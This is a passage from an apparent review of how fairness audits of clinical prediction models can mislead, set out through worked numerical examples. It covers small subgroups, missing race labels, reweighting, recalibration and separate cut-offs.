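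Small groups can also make a fair model look biased. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in all ten subgroups of an audit, and each subgroup has 20 cases. By chance alone, the best and worst results will differ by about 27 percentage points on average, so an auditor who reports only the largest gap will nearly always find a disparity.

### A gap that wasn't statistically significant

Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, tested a model that warns of emergencies such as cardiac arrest in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. The model ran for 90 days without showing its alerts to staff. It detected 73% of 99 emergencies 1 to 24 hours in advance, compared with 39% for the unit's existing rule-based tool. The researchers write that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups".

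One model had a sensitivity of 0.83 for white patients and 0.57 for Black patients, so it missed 17% of emergencies in the first group and 43% in the second. The researchers called the model fair because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). That P value means that if the model were equally sensitive for both groups, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. The published confidence intervals imply that the true gap could be anywhere from about 0 to 52 percentage points, so the data are as consistent with a badly biased model as with a fair one.

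Only 15 Black patients had an emergency. The study would have needed about 45 emergencies in each group, or roughly eight months of data from this unit, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The researchers also dropped every subgroup with fewer than ten emergencies, so the results omit the patients for whom the evidence is weakest. They acknowledge that the small numbers limit their conclusions, and an earlier test on admissions from 2021–2022 found no bias by race. But the 90-day results alone don't support a claim of fairness.

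*Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* also reports parity across cancer types because the difference had a P value of 0.7, although the model's F1 score ranged from 0.46 for head and neck cancer to 0.99 for skin cancer. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* more cautiously describes its comparison of groups as exploratory. One of its datasets had one Asian and two Black participants.

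An auditor can avoid this mistake by calling the model fair only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within the largest acceptable gap. With a limit of 10 points, the Philadelphia model would fail because its interval extends to 52 points. A model with 246 cases in each group and the same measured sensitivity of 80% would pass because its interval extends only to 7 points.

### What an audit is able to detect

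Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on invented patients, so they knew the true cause of every gap. They simulated 16 diseases and compared groups by 15 characteristics, such as race, age, income and housing. For each characteristic, they measured the largest gap between any two groups in either sensitivity or false positive rate. They also calculated the smallest gap that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting:

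minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of cases in the smallest group, and p is a reference rate that they set at 0.30.

The size of a gap was a poor guide to whether it was statistically significant. The average gap by race was 0.274 and was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases. The average gap by food security was smaller, at 0.185, but significant for all 16, because its smallest group had 123 cases on average, compared with nine for the smallest racial group. Across the 15 characteristics, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the number of significant results was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when Roy and colleagues divided each gap by its minimum detectable gap.

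In Roy and colleagues' study, the average gap between age groups was 0.113 and was never significant, but with about 30 cases in the smallest group, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 0.33 or more. A report of "no significant difference by age" would therefore be accurate but nearly useless. Roy and colleagues recommend printing the minimum detectable gap next to every result. Their data are entirely synthetic, so the study shows how audits behave but does not measure the size of gaps among real patients.

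### When groups really differ

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model, tested on plenty of representative data, will generally perform unequally across groups that differ.

Suppose a patient's record can show few, some or clear signs of a disease, and the risk of having the disease is 5%, 30% or 80% respectively in both groups. The model predicts these risks correctly and adds everyone with a risk above 50% to the cohort, so it includes only the patients with clear signs.

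| Signs in the record | True risk | Group a: patients (cases) | Group b: patients (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 5% | 800 (40) | 700 (35) |
| Some | 30% | 50 (15) | 200 (60) |
| Clear | 80% | 150 (120) | 100 (80) |
| Total | 17.5% | 1,000 (175) | 1,000 (175) |

The disease is equally common in groups a and b, and the model's precision is 80% in both. But the model finds 120 of 175 cases in group a (69%) and only 80 of 175 in group b (46%), because more of group b's cases have ambiguous records. This gap harms patients in group b. Retraining the model on the same records would not close it, but a further test for patients with some signs of the disease might.

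Equal performance can be just as misleading. Another model that found 46% of cases in both groups would pass an audit for equal sensitivity, but it would miss 40 people in group a whose records were clear enough to identify them.

#### Weighted estimation

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison to the usual one. In the example, the auditor can weight the patients in group a so that their mix of records matches group b's. Each patient with few signs gets a weight of 700/800 (0.875), each with some signs 200/50 (4), and each with clear signs 100/150 (0.67). Group a then has 35, 60 and 80 cases in the three rows. The model's sensitivity in group a is now 46%, the same as in group b, so the mix of records explains the entire gap.

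Suppose that doctors record fewer signs for patients in group b, so that those with some signs have a true risk of 60%. Group b then has 235 cases, and the model finds 34% of them. Weighted sensitivity in group a is still 46%, which leaves a 12-point gap unexplained. The hospital can correct this fault. A model that used the true risk in group b would include its patients with some signs and find 85% of the group's cases.

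In this example, a patient with some signs counts four times in each group, so a few unusual patients could distort the result. Pfohl and colleagues prefer to weight the whole population to match the subgroup, which keeps every weight between 0 and 1.

The auditor also has to decide which feature to match on, and the right choice depends on why the groups differ.

| How the groups differ | What to match on |
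|---|---|
| They have different mixes of records, but the same record means the same risk | The contents of the record |
| The disease is more common in one group, but looks the same in the records of everyone who has it | Whether patients have the disease, if the model doesn't use group membership |
| The same record means a different risk | The predicted risk, if the model uses group membership and predicts as well as possible for each group |

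The auditor usually can't tell from performance figures alone which row applies. Pfohl and colleagues therefore ask auditors to state their assumptions in a causal diagram, with arrows showing what affects what, and to justify the diagram with knowledge of the subject. For example, an arrow might show that patients' access to care affects which signs doctors record.

In tests on Californian census data, differences in the recorded data explained much of the variation in performance between racial groups when models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, but generally did not explain it when models predicted who had public health insurance.

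A weighted comparison can't show whether a gap between groups is unavoidable or comes from a bad model. If patients with the same record have the same risk in both groups, any model that ignores group membership will show no gap after weighting, however poor its predictions are. Auditors therefore need to check how accurate the model is in each group, and whether a better one exists.

### When the data leave people out

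Weighting also fails if the patients in the test data don't represent the people the model will serve. Pfohl and colleagues simulated data in which a person's chance of being included depended on both illness and group. The data included 80% of healthy people in both groups, but 50% of ill people in one group and 25% in the other.

Suppose that people with a certain record have a 50% risk of illness in both groups. The rates among people who enter the data are

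0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 38%

0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 24%

A model trained on these data would learn to predict 38% for the first group and 24% for the second. An audit using the same data would find that both predictions matched the observed rates, so the model would appear calibrated. With a 30% cut-off, the model would include everyone with this record in the first group and nobody with it in the second, although the true risk is the same in both groups.

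Pfohl and colleagues explain that the way selection distorts an audit depends on what determines who enters the data. If entry depends only on the contents of the record and group membership, a good model that uses both will still be accurate for everyone. If it depends only on illness, the predictions will be wrong by the same amount in each group. If it depends on illness together with group membership or the contents of the record, the comparison between groups becomes unreliable. Detecting this requires information from outside the data, such as a disease registry or tests on people who seldom go to the hospital.

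### Looking for the cause in the wrong place

Some audits also try to identify what causes a gap, and this can go wrong without warning. Roy and colleagues tested for two possible causes, which were that the model relied on misleading features that stand in for group membership and that one group had more wrong outcome labels. To test for the first, they replaced the suspect features with values typical of another group and measured how much the predictions changed.

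The diagnostic was correct in all 144 controlled cases. Roy and colleagues then gave it the wrong features to test in 48 runs where misleading features caused the disparity. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and wrongly attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. When the model and the labels both contributed to the disparity in every run, the diagnostic attributed it to the model in 21 runs and to the labels in 27, because it could return only one answer. An auditor should therefore list which features a diagnostic tested and treat its answer as a lead to investigate.

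Monitoring over time had a similar weakness. With its alarm at a middle setting, the system detected 40 of 48 deliberate changes in the gap between insurance groups and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm threshold that works well in one hospital may therefore work poorly in another.

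### Missing and broad group labels

An audit by race can include only patients whose race is known, and the Stanford phenotype study left out the rest. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), race or ethnicity was known for about 81% of 257,322 patients in a New York hospital system. At Columbia, race is missing for most patients, and only 7.3% of all patients have a recorded race other than white. Jeanselme and colleagues therefore advise caution about their finding that pretrained models have narrower gaps.

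Missing labels distort an audit if the model performs worse for the patients who lack them. Suppose a model finds 80% of cases among Black patients whose race is recorded and 50% among those whose race isn't. If race is missing for 60% of Black patients with the condition, the model's true sensitivity is

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%

while the audit reports 80%.

Some researchers estimate missing race and ethnicity data. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* lacked these data for 45% of patients and estimated them from names and neighbourhoods. It analysed four groups, excluding American Indian, Alaskan Native and multiracial patients because there were too few. In an earlier study, the estimation method had distinguished these groups with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97. The cancer registry in *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology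 Reports Using Language Models* doesn't record ethnicity, so the researchers inferred it from names alone and acknowledged the method's many caveats.

Wrong guesses about patients' groups usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose true sensitivity is 80% in group a and 60% in group b. If 20% of the cases labelled b are really from group a, and 5% of those labelled a are really from group b, the audit measures 79% and 64%, a gap of 15 points instead of 20. Wrong guesses can also exaggerate a gap, for example if the method tends to label Black patients in wealthier, mostly white neighbourhoods as white, so that the patients it labels as Black tend to be those with the worst access to care.

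Broad categories can hide differences even when every label is correct. Suppose the category "Asian" contains 80 cases from one community, where a model's sensitivity is 85%, and 20 from another, where it is 55%. Sensitivity for the whole category is 79%, close to the 80% for everyone else, so the gap between the two communities doesn't show in the audit. Feeney and colleagues cite work by Movva and colleagues showing that coarse racial categories can conceal disparities in clinical risk scores. They note, for example, that a single "Asian" category obscures South Asians' higher risk of heart disease.

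The category "Other" is even harder to interpret. Feeney and colleagues went back to the hospital records for one heart dataset and found that the patients previously listed as "Other" were mostly Asian or had no race specified. In the Philadelphia study, "Other" combined Asian, American Indian, Pacific Islander and Middle Eastern children, among others, so the sensitivity of 0.69 for this category doesn't describe any particular group. Labels can also change between visits, and 16 children in that study had several races or ethnicities on record.

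### Borrowing strength from other groups

When a group is small, the best remedy is to add real cases, for example from several hospitals or years. Where this isn't possible, a statistical model can pool information across subgroups. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a regression approach by Herlihy and colleagues that does this for combinations of characteristics. To estimate performance for older Black women, such a model also uses results for other older patients, other Black patients and other women.

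A common form of pooling takes a weighted average of the subgroup's own result and the result that its characteristics predict:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × predicted result

w = τ² / (τ² + p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the subgroup's own result, n is its number of cases, and τ is how far subgroup results typically fall from their predicted values. Suppose a cohort model finds 8 of 16 cases among older Black women (50%), while the pattern in other groups predicts 75%, and τ is 5 points. Then w, the weight on the subgroup's own result, is about 0.14, and the pooled estimate is about 72%. If the model instead found 80 of 160 cases, w would be about 0.62 and the estimate about 60%.

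Pooling prevents an auditor from overreacting to a few unlucky cases. But if the model does fail older Black women in particular, the pooled estimate of 72% will not show it until many more cases accumulate. The report should therefore give the raw counts next to the estimate.

### Testing on synthetic patients

A more ambitious remedy is to generate synthetic patients. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, trained a generator on intensive-care data to produce patients of a chosen age, sex and ethnicity, each with 24 hours of measurements of four vital signs. They wanted to know whether a large synthetic group would give a better estimate of a model's performance than a small real one.

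They divided real patients into 32 subgroups by age, sex and ethnicity. In each subgroup, they treated a prediction model's AUROC on 80% of the patients as its true performance, then compared it with the AUROC on the remaining 20% and on a synthetic group as large as the 80%. The table shows the average error across subgroups.

| Data and prediction task | Error with small real group | Error with large synthetic group |
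|---|---|---|
| Multi-hospital data, death | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| Multi-hospital data, stay over three days | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| Boston data, death | 0.142 | 0.081 |
| Boston data, stay over three days | 0.067 | 0.042 |

Synthetic patients reduced the average error by about a third to two-fifths and gave the more accurate estimate in 72–84% of subgroups. But an average error of 0.081 is still more than twice the AUROC gap of 0.03 that Roller and colleagues found between White and Black patients in older data from the same Boston hospital.

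The test also favours the synthetic patients, because the generator had trained on all the real patients in each subgroup, including the 80% used as the ground truth. A hospital with records for only 20 patients from a group could not give a generator this advantage. It could generate 10,000 synthetic patients from those 20 and get a very narrow confidence interval, but the interval would not account for errors in the generator. With so few examples, the generator would rely mostly on patterns from other groups, so its synthetic patients could easily lack the differences that the audit was meant to find.

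## What narrows the gaps, and at what cost

When an audit finds a real gap, a hospital can change the data, the training, the model's output or the rule for who enters the cohort. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of such repairs, most of them aimed at racial or ethnic bias. About 85% reported success, but none tested a repair in real clinical care. The studies also judged success by comparing groups, and a gap can close because the model improves for one group or gets worse for the other. If a model finds 80% of cases in one group and 60% in another, raising the second figure to 80% closes the gap, but so does lowering the first to 60%.

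### Adding data

People often suggest collecting more data. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this on intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients. They then added 1,000 more, either from the same hospital or from another, and measured how accuracy changed for each racial group.

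At one hospital, extra data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. At another, extra data improved accuracy overall and for White patients, but sometimes lowered it sharply for Black and "Other" patients, even when the extra patients came from that hospital. Choosing the source with the most patients from the target group, or the highest share of them, did not reliably help. Choosing the source whose patients most resembled the hospital's own did not help either.

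Changes in accuracy for minority groups did track one measure, the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. The link is partly arithmetic, because a model that flags 5% of a group in which 15% have the outcome must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. A hospital can calculate the difference only if it has recorded outcomes for the group.

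Tan and colleagues then recalibrated each model on 200 held-out patients. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after adding a source, first without recalibration and then with it.

| Source added | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 / +3.4 | +6.1 / +8.7 | +2.3 / +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 / +1.5 | +1.2 / +0.1 | +0.7 / +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 / −5.9 | −3.4 / −13.0 | −3.4 / +1.2 |

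They conclude that combining a good source with recalibration generally works best. But in the bottom row, where the source was bad, recalibration reduced the loss for White patients and increased it for everyone else. This may be because the 200 patients used for recalibration would have been mainly White at most of these hospitals.

The results for minority patients are noisy. The first hospital had 132 "Other" patients among 2,456, so a test set of 400 would include about 21. In the Boston data, adding emergency admissions to a mortality model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but there were only 17 Black patients among the urgent admissions, so the drop amounts to less than one patient. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because if 10% of patients die, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate.

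### Changing how the model trains

Reweighting keeps the same patients but makes some count for more in training. The usual formula gives each patient in group g with outcome y the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

which makes the outcome look equally common in every group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated what happens when it isn't. In one setting, a group made up 20% of patients, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, against 10% of everyone else. The overall rate is 10.7%, so each case in the group gets a weight of 10.7/13.5, or 0.79, and each case outside it gets 1.07. The model then learns to underestimate risk in the group where the condition is more common.

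Across 3,000 simulated datasets, the share of cases missed in the small group rose by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but roughly three-quarters of that narrowing came from this increase. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the additional missed cases.

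The simulated labels were accurate. If doctors had missed many of the group's cases, so that only 7% of the group had a recorded diagnosis, each recorded case would get a weight of 1.34 and the model would raise its estimates for the group. Ionescu and colleagues accept that this may partly correct the bias. Reweighting therefore harms a group whose higher rate is real and may help one whose lower rate comes from missed diagnoses, and a developer can't tell from the records alone which situation applies.

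#### Copying records from one group

Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, trained a separate model for each target group. To predict deaths among Black intensive-care patients, they added up to 19 extra copies of the records of Black patients who had died, trained a model at each step and kept the best one.

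The original model predicted 61% of all deaths but only 50% of deaths among Black patients. For four poorly served groups, copying raised the share of deaths predicted by 6% to 38%. In a separate test on breast cancer, it raised that share among Asian patients from 62% to 78%. Among patients under 30, however, the new model wrongly predicted death for more survivors, and its average accuracy across deaths and survivors fell.

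Copying records adds no new patients. The training data held about 1,400 Black patients, of whom perhaps 190 died, and a model trained on 20 copies of each of those 190 records may overfit to them. Afrose and colleagues also assume that under-representation is the only source of bias, so their method does not correct for deaths or diagnoses that the record describes poorly.

#### Training for the worst-served group

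Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients. A worst-group objective minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise max over g of L_g

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, compared several versions of this with ordinary training. They also tried training a separate model for each group, sampling equally from each group, and choosing the final model by its performance in the group where it did worst. They defined groups by race, sex and age, and predicted death, long stays and readmission using records of 212,140 Stanford patients and two intensive-care datasets.

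With few exceptions, no method outperformed ordinary training on all the data for any group. The clearest gain was in calibration for Black patients in the Stanford mortality model, where equal sampling cut the average calibration error from 0.0065 to about 0.003. Training to improve results for the worst-performing age group made predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

One reason may be that a high loss doesn't always mean a bad model. At Stanford, 0.6% of patients aged 30–44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75–89. A model that predicted only these rates would have an average loss of 0.037 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older. The objective would then focus on the older patients just because more of them die. Pfohl and colleagues tried adjusting for this, which reduced the damage but didn't produce a better model.

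Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving on standard practice may require more patients from the group, or extra information that makes the outcome easier to predict. In Tan and colleagues' study, extra patients often didn't help, which suggests that collecting extra information deserves more attention than it gets. Pfohl and colleagues mostly trained large models on large datasets, and they acknowledge that other methods might do better when a group is extremely small.

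*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), which studies abusive comments and not patients, reports that a worst-group objective removed the calibration gap between groups by making the model badly calibrated for everyone. The overall calibration error rose from 0.013 to 0.134.

#### Fitting the groups together

In Khor and colleagues' colorectal cancer study, separate models for each racial group did worse than a single one. Do, Nandi and colleagues (2021), in *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations*, fitted one logistic regression per group, all at the same time. Leaving out a term that removes unhelpful features, the method minimises

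Σ_k L_k(β_k) + λ_F × F + λ_S × Σ_{j<k} |β_j − β_k|

Here β_k is the list of coefficients for group k and L_k is the average loss in that group. F measures how much average scores differ between groups, calculated separately for people with and without the outcome. The last term pulls the groups' coefficients towards each other, so a small group's estimates draw on a large group's data unless its own data clearly support different coefficients.

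In simulations with 500 patients in one group and 50 to 300 in the other, the joint model ranked the smaller group's patients more accurately than separate models or a single model did. Its advantage was largest when the smaller group had the fewest patients, and accuracy for the larger group did not fall. A single model with a fairness penalty often narrowed the gap by ranking the larger group's patients less accurately.

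Do and colleagues then predicted deaths among 11,594 COVID-19 patients aged 50 or over in New York, of whom only 929 were 85 or older. The joint model ranked patients better than separate models in all four age groups. It beat a single model in the three older groups and matched it for patients aged 50–64. In the joint model, a high body mass index was associated with a higher risk of death in patients under 75, but the effect was smaller or reversed in the oldest patients. A single coefficient for all ages would have hidden this difference.

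A strong fairness penalty would distort predicted risks in at least one age group. About 4% of the youngest group died, against 33% of the oldest, so a typical survivor aged 90 had been in more danger than a typical survivor aged 55. F nevertheless pushes survivors' average scores in the two groups together. These results can't rule out such distortion, because AUROC within each group wouldn't detect it.

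#### Weighting types of data

FAME, from Hooman, Wu and colleagues' *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025), combines demographic details, coded clinical data and notes. In each round of training, it measures how unevenly errors fall across groups when predicting from each type of data alone, and gives more weight to the types with more even errors. It also adds the unevenness of the combined model's errors to the loss.

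In 33,721 intensive-care patients in Boston, FAME predicted death with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for four other methods. It also had the lowest error disparity, at 0.44%, compared with 0.79% for the next best. For predicting mechanical ventilation, its disparity was 2.77%, higher than for two of the other methods. Its AUROC for predicting long stays was 1.00, which is hard to believe for a forecast from a patient's first 24 hours and suggests that the outcome leaked into the input data.

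The weighting may not be responsible for the improvement. Hooman and colleagues also tested a version of FAME that kept the weights but left out the step for selecting individual features. For death and ventilation, its error disparity was higher than that of a model that averaged the three types of data.

### Changing the output

Recalibration leaves the model alone and converts its scores into new risks. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, α and β:

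new risk = σ(α × log-odds of old risk + β)

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Fitting α and β separately for each group changes the risks but not the order of patients within a group, as Roy and colleagues note. A single fit for everyone can backfire. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, it improved overall calibration but widened the differences between groups.

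Group recalibration would fully correct the invented severity example, in which minority patients' records captured half of their illness. Patients with an estimated risk of 21% would move to 40%, and everyone whose true risk exceeded 30% would enter the cohort. This works because the records understate every minority patient's severity by the same factor, so they still rank these patients correctly. Where under-recording varies from patient to patient, recalibration cannot correct the ranking. It also needs outcomes that doctors recorded equally well for each group. Otherwise, the new risk estimates would reflect missed diagnoses.

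#### Better calibration, worse sensitivity

In the next example, a model overestimates risk for some members of group b. The cohort takes everyone with a risk above 20%.

| Original score | Patients in each group | True risk in group a (cases) | True risk in group b (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 5% (35) | 5% (35) |
| 25% | 200 | 25% (50) | 15% (30) |
| 60% | 100 | 60% (60) | 60% (60) |
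| Total | 1,000 | 14.5% (145) | 12.5% (125) |

The original model includes 300 people from each group in the cohort and finds 110 of 145 cases in group a (76%) and 90 of 125 in group b (72%). Recalibrating group b lowers the predicted risk of its middle 200 patients from 25% to 15%, so they drop out of the cohort. Every predicted risk is now correct, but sensitivity in group b falls to 60 of 125 (48%), and the sensitivity gap between the groups grows from 4 to 28 percentage points.

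The hospital could then lower group b's cut-off to 10%. The group's sensitivity would return to 72%, but among the middle 200, staff would check nearly six people without the condition for each case, whereas a 20% cut-off allows at most four. If the hospital chose 20% on medical grounds, applying it to both groups means accepting the gap in sensitivity.

#### Choosing separate cut-offs

Software can search for the cut-offs that minimise errors while keeping the gap between groups below a limit. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) describes a tool that sometimes has to pick at random between two cut-offs to meet the limit exactly, so two patients from the same group with the same score could be classified differently.

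Separate cut-offs are hard to set for small groups. Afrose and colleagues found that they made little difference for large groups and worsened predictions for small ones, such as patients under 30, probably because the cut-off fitted a few validation patients too closely. A cut-off chosen to catch 16 of 20 cases has an expected sensitivity near 80%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

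The ethical objection to separate cut-offs is that people with the same risk get different treatment because of their group. In the example, a patient in group b with a 15% risk enters the cohort, while someone in group a with the same risk would not. Defenders can reply that a shared cut-off on a miscalibrated score already does this, since a score of 25% meant a 25% risk in group a and a 15% risk in group b. Recalibrating group b and keeping one cut-off has the same effect as giving it a higher cut-off on the original score. Separate cut-offs are therefore much easier to defend on a raw score than on true risk.

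Doctors also use separate cut-offs in some ordinary care, such as diagnosing anaemia at a lower haemoglobin level in women than in men. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a study protocol from Oman, plans separate cut-offs by sex, age or region if the share of missed cases differs by more than 10 percentage points. Race is a weaker basis, because it is a social category, many records lack it and some people belong to several groups. A hospital could instead set cut-offs by the length of the record. This would include many people with poor access to care, whatever their race, but also healthy people who seldom see a doctor.

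In the United States, a race-specific cut-off is open to legal objection because it makes race an input to the decision. It would probably bring a patient-care tool under the Section 1557 duty to reduce the risk of discrimination. It also deliberately treats patients differently by race, which Title VI restricts. Because HHS no longer pursues unintended effects under its Title VI regulations, a hospital may face less legal risk if it leaves an unintended gap alone than if it corrects the gap with race-specific cut-offs.

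The hospital could use race only in the audit and lower the shared cut-off for everyone until the worst-served group reaches a minimum sensitivity. This would cause more false alarms in every group. Section 1557 also covers age and sex, so the same caution applies to cut-offs based on them.

### Repairs compared on the same patients

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes*, tested one method for reducing bias at each stage of modelling. They predicted death or readmission within six months for 6,207 heart-failure patients in Florida, with separate models for the two main types of heart failure. The first method altered the input features to weaken their links with race or sex. The second trained the model against a second model that predicts the patient's group from the first model's predictions. The third adjusted the output by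 group.

The gap between two groups can be measured as the ratio of their shares of missed cases, where 1 means parity. In heart failure with normal pumping strength, one method moved the Black-to-White ratio from 0.78 to 0.87. In heart failure with weak pumping, another moved the Hispanic-to-White ratio from 1.22 to 0.99. All three methods tested reduced accuracy somewhat, and the models were already weak, with AUROCs of only about 0.60 and 0.64.

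The Hispanic result may be a real gain. The Black–White result is doubtful, because a ratio of 0.78 means the original model missed a smaller share of Black patients than of White patients. If it missed 31% of Black cases and 40% of White cases, for example, the ratio could rise to 0.87 because the White rate fell to 36% or because the Black rate rose to 35%, and the second change would help neither group.

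The study of opioid treatment compared reweighting, training under a fairness constraint, and separate cut-offs when predicting who would stay in treatment. All three narrowed the gaps, but often by raising errors for at least one group. Separate cut-offs often raised error rates in every group compared, and with one neural network they widened the racial gap in false alarms to 14.87 points.

Another 2026 study, *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An), compared a repaired model with a plain one of the same kind for predicting 30-day readmission in patients with diabetes. The repaired model also received indicators of missing data and weighted patients so that the racial mix matched a target population.

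| Measure on 20,203 hospital stays | Plain model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| Largest racial gap in share flagged | 20.6 points | 12.4 points |
| Lowest group sensitivity divided by highest | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Brier score (average squared error of the predicted risk) | 0.231 | 0.213 |

The gap between groups narrowed in the share of patients the model flagged but widened in the share of readmissions it caught, though the intervals around the sensitivity ratios overlap widely. The Brier score improved, but about 11% of patients returned, and giving everyone a risk of 11% would score 0.099, so both models' risks were far too unreliable to use directly. On a second dataset, of insurance claims, the gap in the share flagged grew from 69 to 73 percentage points. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An describe the result as a trade-off, not a general improvement.

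### Changing the cohort rule

The simplest repairs change the phenotype definition without changing the model. Requiring two visits with the diagnosis code excludes people whose doctor entered the code while ruling the disease out, but it also drops patients who rarely attend, so it can underrepresent groups with poor access to care.

| Rule | Found in the group | Found elsewhere | Precision | Patients on the list |
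|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two visits | 60 of 100 | 765 of 900 | 90% | 917 |
| One visit | 85 of 100 | 837 of 900 | 70% | 1,317 |

Dropping the second-visit requirement adds 400 people, 97 of whom have the disease, including 25 from the group. Staff could accept the two-visit patients automatically and read only the 400 extra charts, which would take about 100 hours at 15 minutes each. The cohort would then gain the 97 cases without the 303 false positives.

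Widening a drug list works the same way. Adding insulin to the list for type 2 diabetes, as Sun and colleagues suggest, also brings in people with type 1, so the definition needs another criterion to separate the two types. A developer can test each added drug on a sample of charts from each subgroup before adopting it.

For similarity tools, searching only within a small group gives neighbours whose records mean the same thing, but they are further away. A tempting compromise is to take the close matches from the group first and fill the list with other patients. In the earlier example of 3,000 group members among 100,000 patients, with five features, only about seven members would lie within a cube that spans 30% of each feature's range. If the other 43 of 50 neighbours came from the majority, the risk estimate for the minority patient in the severity example would be

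0.14 × 40% + 0.86 × 20% ≈ 23%

which is hardly better than the original 21%. Recalibrating the estimate by group keeps the whole pool of neighbours and does more good, provided that the hospital has enough recorded outcomes for the group.

The tool can also withhold its estimate and warn the user when a patient has too few close neighbours, instead of always returning k names. A developer sets the maximum distance and the minimum number of patients within it. The warnings will mostly affect small groups. In the same example, a rule that required 20 neighbours from the patient's own group would withhold the estimate from most of its members, while a cube of the same size around a majority patient would hold over 200 people. Patients without an estimate need another route, such as a specialist's opinion or manual review, so that the warning doesn't exclude them.

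A warning based on distance alone will miss a patient whose thin record looks just like a healthier person's. A second trigger, such as fewer than three visits on record, would catch some of these patients, but staff would also have to review many healthy people who rarely see a doctor.
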